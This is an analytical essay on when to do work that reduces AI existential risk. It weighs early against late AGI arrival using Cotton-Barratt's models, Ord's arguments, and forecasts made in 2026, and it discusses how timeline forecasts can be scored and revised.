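In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked when an hour of work against human extinction and similar catastrophes does the most good. His main reason for delay was "nearsightedness". The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have helped more than research. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

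Some other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. One is what Ord called course setting, working out whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction. Another is self-improvement, such as getting a degree or gaining political influence, which brings benefits for the rest of a career. The largest gains may come from growth. An hour spent persuading people to join a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, whereas money invested in the stock market might only buy twice as much labour after two or three decades.

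Ord's only argument for starting the research itself early was serial depth. Some problems have stages that people must finish in order, like the floors of a skyscraper, so adding more people at the end doesn't help much. He was less sure of this than of anything else in the paper, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on growth, skills and direction, and leave most research on specific risks to later decades. Some early research was still worth doing for its side effects, such as convincing academics that the subject was respectable.

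This advice relied on survey median dates of 2040 and 2050, from which Ord inferred that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If AGI came after 15 years instead, many of the people recruited in 2014 would have had little time to do research, and AGI would arrive before the decades he had set aside for it. His argument needed some estimate of how likely AGI was to come that early.

### Early and late AI as two problems

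In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared problem S (for "soon"), in which roughly human-level AGI arrives within 20 years, with problem L (for "later"), in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He left out longer waits, and the possibility that AGI never comes, because work done at the time would probably matter less in those cases.

The 20-year boundary was a rough guess at where the best strategies diverge. If AGI is coming soon, it makes sense to do the research directly, and perhaps to gamble on assumptions about what the AI will look like, whereas a later arrival leaves time to recruit people first. Cotton-Barratt thanked Dewey for discussing the topic with him, and Dewey later used the same 20-year boundary in his test for grants.

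Many people will have the chance to prepare for AGI that arrives in 2065, but only those already working on the problem, or about to start, can prepare for AGI that arrives in 2025. Each person therefore does a larger share of the total work if AGI comes early. To find out how much that matters, Cotton-Barratt needed to know how quickly the returns to extra work diminish.

### Why the total amount of work matters

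He had already worked on this in an essay about problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. In that essay, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that people solve it once they have put D units of work into it. If they are very ignorant about D, they might think it equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between some lowest plausible value, x, and some highest one, y. The chance that they will have succeeded by the time their total work reaches z is then

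ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a safety problem could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and each of the four tenfold ranges in that span has a 25 per cent chance of containing the true figure. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same amount but takes ten times as much additional work.

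The chance of success therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of the work, and one extra unit of work adds about 1 / (z × ln(y/x)). One more researcher-year adds 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100 researcher-years, and 0.011 when the total is 1,000. This total includes all the work people will have done by the time they need the solution, even work that nobody has started yet.

Let r(S) and r(L) be these totals for the two problems. (In the threshold formula, r stood for a reduction in risk, but here it stands for resources.) Let n(S) and n(L) be the relevance of work done now, allowing for nearsightedness, and let p(S) and p(L) be the probabilities that AGI arrives in each period. The value of an extra unit of work on the early problem is then proportional to p(S) × n(S) / r(S), and the same goes for the late one. Dividing the first by the second gives Cotton-Barratt's first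 model:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

A result above 1 means that an extra unit of work does more good on the early problem. The ln(y/x) term cancels out if people are equally unsure how hard the two problems are. Even if the plausible difficulties spanned six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, the result would change only by a factor of two.

Ord gave nearsightedness as a reason to delay research, but in this formula it favours work on AI that arrives early, because people can see AI that is 10 years away more clearly than AI that is 50 years away. The two uses are consistent because Ord was comparing research now with research later on the same threat, and if AGI comes early there may be no later period in which to do the research.

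### If early work attracts later work

The first model assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much other people do afterwards, an assumption Cotton-Barratt thought particularly questionable. Ord's case for building a movement depends on there being such an effect. The second model therefore goes to the other extreme and assumes that the total work on each problem grows exponentially, and that anyone who raises the total so far by 1 per cent also raises it by 1 per cent at every later date.

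With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 researcher-years or 100,000. The eventual size of the field no longer matters, and neither does the date. What matters is the percentage that one more unit of work adds now, which depends on how much people have already done. If h is that past work,

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

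If researchers have put 30 years of work into late AI and 10 into early AI, one more year increases the work on late AI by about 3 per cent and the work on early AI by 10 per cent. Before accounting for how likely each scenario is, the extra year is three times as valuable when spent on early AI.

Cotton-Barratt said that this model probably favours late AI too much, since it allows the field to grow exponentially for up to 70 years. The model also leaves out nearsightedness, which is somewhat reasonable because people who join later can work on whatever has turned out to matter by then.

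### What the estimates gave

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios. Eight of them estimated the ratio of probabilities after discussing it. Each of the other ratios has five estimates, made without discussion.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
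| Total work, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work, h(L)/h(S) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| **Result of model one** | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| **Result of model two** | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

With the median estimates, extra work on the early problem is about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one in the first model, even though AGI is between four and five times as likely to come late. In the second model, extra work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the true answer lay between the two, and took the results as weak support for putting more effort into early AGI.

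The support is weak because the estimates vary so much. In the first model, the lowest answers give about 0.12 and the highest about 150. This range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, since each end combines the most extreme answers to every question, and perhaps nobody gave all of them. But Cotton-Barratt pointed out that even swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion. He was more confident that neither problem beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project on either one will often beat an ordinary project on the other.

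Uncertainty about the total amount of work also raises the expected value of an extra unit. Suppose the early problem is equally likely to receive 100 researcher-years or 1,000, for an average of 550. The expected value of an extra researcher-year depends on the average of 1/r, where r is the total, so it is the same as if the total were known to be about 180. Most of that value comes from the case where few others work on the problem, because an extra researcher matters much more there.

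### The probability at which early work wins

With the median estimates, the factors other than the probabilities multiply to 15 in the first model and 3 in the second. Early work is therefore the better choice when p(S) is more than a fifteenth of p(L) in the first model, or more than a third in the second. If p(L) is 60 per cent, the break-even values of p(S) are 4 per cent and 20 per cent.

| Chance of AGI within 20 years | Model one | Model two |
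|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 30% | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Karnofsky's 10 per cent falls between the two break-even points. A funder who accepts it should favour early work if they believe the first model and late work if they believe the second. Arguing about whether the true probability is 8 or 12 per cent would therefore be a waste of time, and they would do better to find out how much today's research attracts further research. At Karnofsky's firm minimum of 1 per cent, late work is the better choice in both models.

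The break-even points also depend on p(L). The sceptical forecaster described earlier, with a median of 2153 and a wide spread, gives about 10 per cent to the first 20 years and about 23 per cent to the next 50. For this person, early work comes out ahead in both models, by factors of 6.6 and 1.3. Someone who thinks AGI is probably more than a century away may still do best to prepare for the first 20 years, because most of the probability they take away from the next 50 goes to dates too distant to work on.

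### If the returns are not logarithmic

The assumption of logarithmic returns is meant for people who know almost nothing about how hard a problem is, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change his conclusions substantially. If the chance of success rose with the square root of total work, the factor of 10 for total work would shrink to about 3.2, and the first model's result would fall from 3.3 to about 1. With no diminishing returns, the result would be 0.33, and late work would be clearly better.

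His essay also describes problems that need a known minimum amount of work. Suppose any solution needs at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, and people will manage only 300 before early AGI arrives. An extra year of work on the early problem then achieves nothing directly, however neglected the problem is. This is probably the best objection to giving early arrival extra weight, because the shortage of time, otherwise a reason to work on the early problem, becomes a reason to give up on it. But the objection requires some confidence about the minimum, and nobody in 2015 had much idea what a solution would involve.

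One more researcher may make no difference to whether the late problem is solved. This would be true if a slow method were certain to work after 100,000 researcher-years and the field would easily do that much within 70 years. The case for early work would then be stronger than in either model.

Cotton-Barratt got a grant to improve the estimates. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (2016), the Future of Life Institute recommended $119,670 for a project called "Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety", as part of a programme that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded. One plan was to measure nearsightedness by studying how people in the past expected to deal with coming challenges. By June 2016, Cotton-Barratt also thought the model should separate scenarios in which one group uses AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else from those in which nobody does.

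Kumar said in an interview that work on distant scenarios might turn out to be "completely confused", because researchers weren't thinking about the right kinds of things. His example was safety work on deep neural networks, which would be wasted if AGI used a different architecture, as Karnofsky had once feared. But the leading AI systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks.

### Hedging or betting

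Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would, by default, do too little to prepare for AGI arriving early. He gave the example of a 1 per cent chance that it comes soon. In most of the other 99 cases, that chance will seem in hindsight to have been practically zero, and it is hard to ask anyone to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste of time. He could see a case for the opposite bias, because people also like close, concrete problems, but he thought the fear of looking silly was stronger.

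Writing for Forethought in 2026, Ord still thought that governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against early arrival. But he suspected that people already working on AI risk had gone too far and were betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it. He wasn't sure, since it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years. He defined it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at about 1 in 5. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have much effect, so a new one would have a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, but would keep 80 per cent of its expected value. Ord had once hesitated to write *The Precipice*,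 his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he was glad he went ahead.

Ord gave other examples of slow projects that had paid off. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. AI governance had grown in ten years from an idea of Allan Dafoe's into a field with hundreds of practitioners. These examples are all successes, and most new books and organisations have much less effect, but Ord claimed only that people should not rule out such projects. He guessed that an option that takes 5 to 10 years to pay off and looks best before people consider timelines would still be best about half the time after they do.

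### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this in a comment but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines. He argued that early scenarios offer more leverage, partly because fewer people will have worked on the problem. Less will also have changed by then, so it is easier to aim the work correctly. Early scenarios are also riskier, and he thought most kinds of work do more good when the risk is high. He added that people tend to think more clearly about a situation that feels near.

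Ord's remark about the book is consistent with this, but it covers only the chance that the book comes too late. The alternative might be direct work on safety, which would be especially valuable in the cases where the book is worthless. Suppose direct work is worth 1 unit if AI comes late and k units if it comes within five years. With a 20 per cent chance of early arrival, its expected value is 0.8 + 0.2k. A book worth B units if AI comes late, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.8B, so the book is the better choice when B is more than 1 + k/4. With a 50 per cent chance of early arrival, B must be more than 1 + k.

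| Value of direct work if AI comes early (k) | Value the book needs, 20% chance of early AI | Value the book needs, 50% chance of early AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 15 | 4.75 | 16 |

The 15 in the last row is the product of Cotton-Barratt's medians for relevance and total work, although he estimated those for a 20-year boundary. If 15 is also right here, a book has to be nearly five times as useful as direct work in a late scenario, even with Ord's odds. Ord acknowledged that the neglect of AI safety gives direct work an extra advantage, which is sometimes larger than the loss from finishing too late.

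The 50 per cent column is closer to Greenblatt's view. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. Ord was forecasting a later event, so their odds are not directly comparable. But someone can reject the book either because they expect AI sooner than Ord does or because of the leverage, even if they agree with him on the other point.

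Both forecasts predate autumn 2026. That November, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that recent events were making him shorten his timelines again, and that enormous changes "may well happen within months rather than years". If so, the question of whether a 10 per cent chance over 20 years deserves extra weight is out of date, since even Ord's median of 2038 implies a more than 50 per cent chance within 20 years. The same trade-off now applies at a boundary of two to five years.

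Greenblatt also expected work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI came late, and expected work aimed at late AI to help less if AI came early. Cotton-Barratt's models leave out this overlap because they treat the two problems as separate. In his second model, early work has 66 per cent of the value of late work. If early work also does more than 34 per cent as much good as late work when AI comes late, and late work doesn't help when AI comes early, then early work is worth more overall.

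Some early work could make a late scenario worse. Cotton-Barratt worried that a movement that seemed confident AI was coming soon would look foolish when it didn't, and would struggle to get attention for the more likely late scenario. Ord gave similar advice in 2026. He also warned people against compromising their values to please those running the leading companies and governments, since other people might be in charge by 2035.

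### A master's degree

A 2026 post in Multiplier shows how easily extra weight for early scenarios can reverse a practical decision. In its example, someone is considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028, make them 40 per cent more effective each year from 2029 to 2036, and make no difference after that. The post measures time by when people will make the most important decisions about AI, because those decisions will not all happen the day some system arrives. It uses rough figures from Greenblatt, who put 15 per cent of the importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent in 2033 to 2036 and 40 per cent later.

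Without the degree, the person's work up to 2036 scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With it, they miss the first 15 but get 1.4 × 45 = 63, so they should take the degree. The post then gives work before 2029 three times the leverage of work from 2029 to 2036. This raises the score without the degree to 90 and leaves the score with it at 63, so the person should go straight into a job.

The multiplier of three came from crudely reusing answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey and, according to the post, may be totally wrong. But the degree is the worse option at any multiplier above 1.2, so even a small extra weight for the early years is enough to reject it. The conclusion is more sensitive to the assumption that the degree makes the person 40 per cent more effective. If it doubled their effectiveness, with the multiplier still at three, both options would score 90.

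### What a prevented catastrophe is worth

The argument so far has treated preventing a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future is otherwise likely to go well.

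MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how good that future would be, and both thought it would be best if automation came in 2035. They thought a handful of people would be more likely to seize control in 2027, and that authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. Taylor valued the future 29 per cent more highly in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and MacAskill 54 per cent more. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

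They thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start at once might well manage this. Funders probably could not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, so they should concentrate on dates nearer 2035. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommended planning for 2045, since a takeover is less likely to wipe out their efforts if AI comes later. Greenblatt had the most sympathy for a similar objection to his own view.

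The estimates are fragile. MacAskill and Taylor said they could easily have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. The estimates are also small compared with the other factors. If an early success were worth a third less than a late one, the break-even probability in Cotton-Barratt's first model would rise only from 4 to 6 per cent.

### How much extra weight

Giving extra weight to early arrival does not mean that everyone should work on the early problem. Each person who moves to it increases r(S), which makes the next person's move less valuable. With Cotton-Barratt's medians for probability and relevance, the two problems are equally worth working on when the early one receives about a third as much total work as the late one. His colleagues' median estimate was that it would receive a tenth as much. On the first model, early work should therefore have grown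 to about 3.3 times its expected level and then stopped growing relative to late work. Cotton-Barratt's view in 2015 that early AGI was getting too little attention and Ord's view in 2026 that specialists were giving it too much could therefore both be right.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July, Ord agreed that work on short timelines was more neglected and more concrete, and that it prepared for the period when society would be least ready. But he said a five-year project that would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good could still be the best choice, even if the chance of AI arriving first cut its value by 20 or even 50 per cent. In the table above, a tenfold advantage is enough in every case except the one that combines a 50 per cent chance of early AI with a k of 15.

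He did not think that each person needed to prepare for every date. People who could achieve something soon should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not drop it, as long as somebody covers each plausible period. To apply this, the field would need to know how many people are preparing for each period, which Ord had said was hard to know.

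## What passing the threshold leaves undecided

Karnofsky used his forecast of "at least 10 per cent within 20 years" to decide whether AI risk deserved a higher priority in 2016. The forecast is of little help to a funder who accepts it and has to choose between projects, or who later has to judge how good it was and how to change it.

### A three-year project and a fifteen-year project

One person puts the chance of AGI within 20 years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 60. If the threshold is 10 per cent, both agree that preparing is worthwhile. They can afford only one of two projects. The first would train safety researchers and take three years, while the second would set up an international inspection system and take fifteen. Either would be useless if AGI arrived before the project was finished.

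If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and p is the chance within 20 years, a project that takes L years has a (1 − p)^(L/20) chance of finishing before AGI arrives.

| Chance of AGI within 20 years | Three-year project finishes in time | Fifteen-year project finishes in time | How much more good the longer project must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 92% | 1.07 times |
| 60% | 87% | 50% | 1.7 times |
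| 90% | 71% | 18% | 4 times |

If the inspection system would do one and a half times as much good as the training, the first person should build the system and the second should train researchers. "At least 10 per cent" is consistent with every row, so it isn't enough to choose between the two projects.

In the threshold formula, a higher chance of early arrival always favours acting, but here it cuts the slower project's expected value by almost half between the first row and the second. Even an exact 20-year probability may not be enough to choose between the projects, because a funder needs the chance of arrival before year 3 and before year 15. For example, someone who puts the whole 60 per cent in the last five years expects both projects to finish in time, and should build the inspection system.

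In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also argue that decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance doesn't tell them much about whether a given action would change that chance. They would rather ask how timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic policies. Their point matters only a little for safety research, whose purpose is to make AI safer and not to delay it. But it is a serious problem for using the threshold formula to value an international halt, because the formula treats p as fixed and a halt would work mainly by lowering p.

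### What 2036 can settle

Suppose one forecaster gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and another gave it 1 per cent. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to 1, because they gave that outcome 90 and 99 per cent. Both comparisons assume that everybody will agree on whether it has arrived, which the vague definition makes doubtful.

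Someone who began with no preference between the two figures would be 91 per cent confident in the 10 per cent figure after an arrival, but only 52 per cent confident in the 1 per cent figure after no arrival. About 24 separate claims like Karnofsky's would have to end without an arrival to support the 1 per cent figure as strongly as one arrival would support the 10 per cent figure. Tested one after another, at 20 years each, they would take almost five centuries.

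This is true of any low probability, not just Karnofsky's. But a forecast that states only a minimum is even harder to score. Someone who put the probability at 10 per cent and someone who put it at 60 could both have agreed with the 2016 claim. If transformative AI arrives, the evidence favours the 60 per cent estimate by 6 to 1, and if it doesn't, it favours the 10 per cent estimate by 2.25 to 1. Scoring Karnofsky's forecast would therefore require his actual estimate, which he did not publish.

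In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls giving a 7 per cent chance that this would happen by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to one of these problems. Todd calls his estimate "woefully off", and the result does favour a forecast of 50 per cent over his by about 7 to 1. But it favours his forecast over one of 1 per cent by the same margin. A 7 per cent chance might have been enough for a mathematics department deciding in 2024 whether to plan for the possibility.

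Forecasts about the next year or two are easier to score. Todd, who was more bullish than most members of his forecasting panel, expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by then, and they were roughly right. Neither the FrontierMath score nor the lack of large economic effects would alone settle a claim about transformative AI, because Karnofsky's rough definition concerns effects and much of his detailed one concerns abilities.

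A detailed scenario can also be graded as it goes along. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary figure was 75 per cent. Karnofsky's claim contained no intermediate predictions, so nobody could have graded it in 2018.

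Forecasters who are right about near-term progress can still be wrong about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2040. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, but that is better evidence that they understood the benchmarks than that HLMI will come by 2040. Ord points out in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that AI keeps going from poor to near-perfect scores on successive benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains after that or ten.

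### Ten years without transformative AI

By 2026, half of Karnofsky's 20 years had passed. If the chance of arrival is the same each year, someone who in 2016 gave transformative AI exactly a 10 per cent chance of arriving within the 20 years, and has since learned only that it has not arrived, should now give it about a 5 per cent chance of arriving in the remaining ten.

But the claim doesn't require a constant rate. The forecaster with a median of 2153 and a wide spread also gave about 10 per cent to the first 20 years, and should now give 6 per cent to the rest of that period. A forecaster with a narrow spread of 0.25 and a median about 27 years after 2016 gave AGI almost no chance of arriving before 2026, and so should still give about 10 per cent. All three forecasters could have accepted the claim in 2016, but their estimates should now differ.

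People have learned a great deal about AI since 2016, and this should have changed their estimates much more than the passage of time alone. To go from 5 per cent to 50 per cent, a forecaster needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Karnofsky had said that some findings, such as a longer list of open problems, could have lowered his figure during the investigation, but he had not said which later developments should raise it, or by how much.

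Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which signs should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. Their examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research. They also recommend using different signs for different decisions. Evidence of dangerous capabilities should guide security measures, while job losses and changes in productivity can guide workforce policy. This is a useful start on a rule for revision, although it specifies only when planners should reconsider their timelines and not how much they should change them.

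The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, tries to revise its forecasts about every three months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed.

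Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even using the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

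Because the forecasters had published a full distribution, they could see at once that something they had thought very unlikely had probably happened. They began looking for what was wrong with the model. Someone who had said only "at least 10 per cent by 2036" would have had no prediction to compare with METR's estimate.

Frequent revision has its own problems. After the August update, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo had gone from 25 per cent to 23 in his estimate of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027. In November, the group put it at 35 to 65 per cent. The two-point change looks like false precision next to such a large jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought that many people who revised their forecasts after METR's report were making up for not having listened earlier, when Anthropic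 and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving. He asked what people had expected METR to find.

### Forecasts made in 2026 for the years to 2036

The forecasts below all cover some or all of what remains of Karnofsky's 20 years, but they concern different events.

| Forecast | Event | Forecast as stated | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, April to May | Most of its panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 | About 13% |
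| Ord, July | AI that could take over the world and at least doubles scientific progress | Median of 2038 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researcher better than the best humans | Likely in 2027 | Over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 | At least 35 to 65% |
| Mowshowitz, November | AI researcher better than the best humans | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Probably over 50% |

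The 13 per cent figure comes from fitting a lognormal curve to the panel's dates for 25 and 50 per cent, then multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that AGI comes this century. It is rough because the panel's medians may not describe any one expert's view. Under Lifland and colleagues' demanding test, an AI counts as a superhuman researcher if a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Their forecast for that system assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz says that, if nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

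Every forecast in the table passes 10 per cent, but the forecasts differ on how much time a project would have. The forecast of the median expert on the panel implies about a three-in-four chance that a fifteen-year project starting at the end of 2026 would finish before the panel agreed that AGI existed. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies that even a three-year project would probably finish after AI had overtaken the best human AI researchers.

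Part of this gap exists because the forecasts concern different events. AI could take over AI research before it can outperform experienced professionals in every other office job, which the panel's definition requires. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and its record suggests that it underestimated the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. METR measured just over three hours for one of Anthropic's models before the poll had closed.

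Another question to the same panel comes closer to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. The institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technologies, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24 per cent chance to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10, or 35 per cent for an impact at least as large as agriculture's. The median expert's answers imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. This fits Karnofsky's argument that transformative AI is a broader event than AGI and so at least as likely, although comparing an average with a median exaggerates or understates the difference.

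Mowshowitz lists other things people may mean by timelines, including when human decisions stop mattering, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. That prediction should not be grouped with forecasts of AGI, because it concerns both when AI would become capable enough and what it would do afterward.

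### When 10 per cent was a bold claim

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in 2025 that it used to take strong evidence to argue for anything like human-level AI in the first half of the century. Her example was a 2016 post in which Karnofsky, by her count, used 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2036. She thought both sides of the debate she remembers made sense. One side said that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and that preparation could take just as long. The other saw no evidence that it would come within 30 years, and wanted to work on existing problems such as bias and surveillance.

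The 10 per cent claim summarised that debate well because the two sides disagreed about it and it bore directly on whether to start work. People who all accept a much higher figure agree on the claim, so it doesn't capture what they disagree about.

Some audiences still reject the idea that advanced AI could arrive soon. A commenter on Toner's essay described a room of leading computational physicists who had recently been asked whether AI would soon be able to do their jobs. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter said that physicists might not know the latest AI systems, but that people in technology might not know how hard physics is. The physicists were judging a narrower event than transformative AI, and AI has made remarkable progress in mathematics since then. But a well-supported argument that the probability is at least 10 per cent would probably do more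 to persuade them to prepare than a median date of 2030 that none of them believes.

### The 10 per cent year as the headline

In a January 2026 forum post, *AI Risk timelines*, Greg Colbourn proposed reporting the year by which AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, instead of the median year. This reverses Karnofsky's approach, which was to estimate the probability of AGI within a fixed period. Colbourn wanted people to treat that year as the deadline for a global treaty against superintelligence, because the whole world is at stake.

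His answer was 2026. He took it from a website that combines forecasts from the prediction platforms Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into a single range, with about a 10 per cent chance that AGI comes before the range begins. He accepted that other forecasts might make it 2027, but thought there would still be a crisis.

The year by which forecasters give AGI a 10 per cent chance of having arrived can sound far more urgent than the same forecasters' median. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers put the 10 per cent year at about 2034 and, once the chance of no AGI this century is included, the median at about 2058. Someone who needs eight years to negotiate a treaty should know the earlier date. But a treaty signed just after that date would still have a 90 per cent chance of being in time, so the 10 per cent year is not a deadline in the ordinary sense. And if the chance of AGI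 were 10 per cent in every year, the 10 per cent year would always be the current year until AGI arrived.

Commenters questioned both the event being forecast and the probability figure. One pointed out that a Metaculus question on "weak AGI" requires a system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on school mathematics and pronoun puzzles, and succeed at the video game Montezuma's Revenge. None of these abilities is dangerous, and a company could train one model on all of them without making it good at much else. Colbourn replied that a single system able to do such different things would implicitly be general. When the commenter explained how training on just those tasks might work, Colbourn accepted the point but said nobody seemed to be doing it.

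This is a serious weakness in using the figure as a deadline. In Colbourn's argument, the dangerous event is the arrival of AI that can automate AI research and quickly improve itself. The commenter sensibly suggested forecasting when such AI will arrive. Lifland and colleagues do so, and their shorter timelines in November make Colbourn's urgency easier to defend than his source does.

Another commenter put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, partly because most AI experts seemed to disagree with the effective altruism community about it. That is less than a hundredth of Karnofsky's firm minimum. Expert opinion does not support so low a figure, since the institute's median expert implies a chance of more than 1 in 10 over nearly the same period. A third commenter put both the chance of AGI in 2026 and the chance of doom if it came below 10 per cent, yet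 still considered AI risk among the most important things to work on. The threshold depends on the action being considered, so 10 per cent has no special significance.

### Whether another forecast would change the plan

In 2025, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, argued that people spent far too much time on timelines. The leader said that the danger had been clear enough for at least two years and that good plans should not depend on every small change in a forecast. The leader also said that people were abandoning projects that might not peak until 2029 to look for faster ones, which were usually worse. In the leader's view, they acted as though work finished after the median date would have no value.

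The complaint about the median date is right. With a median of 2028, there is still a 50 per cent chance that AI comes later, and a project may do some good before reaching its peak. But estimating how much good requires the probability of arrival in each year, so the complaint supports summarising forecasts better rather than ignoring them.

The broader claim holds when every plausible probability is on the same side of the threshold. It fails for the three-year and fifteen-year projects, and it may fail for a pause. In the earlier example, a worldwide halt cost $5 trillion and the threshold was a 50 per cent chance of early arrival. On those invented figures, the person at 60 per cent should support the halt and the person at 10 per cent should oppose it. Campaigners who think a pause is worthwhile on any reasonable forecast must believe that it would cost much less, or prevent much more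 harm, than the example assumes.

One reply to the post agreed that people should plan around a distribution, but argued that careful forecasts had drawn the attention of governments, which most needed convincing. The campaigner worried that such forecasts also caused panic and invited quibbling over numbers. In November 2026, Mowshowitz advised having a plan that works if the crucial events happen in 2027, with a fallback if they take longer. A government can follow that advice without settling whether the chance for 2027 is 40 or 60 per cent, as long as it can afford both the plan and the fallback.

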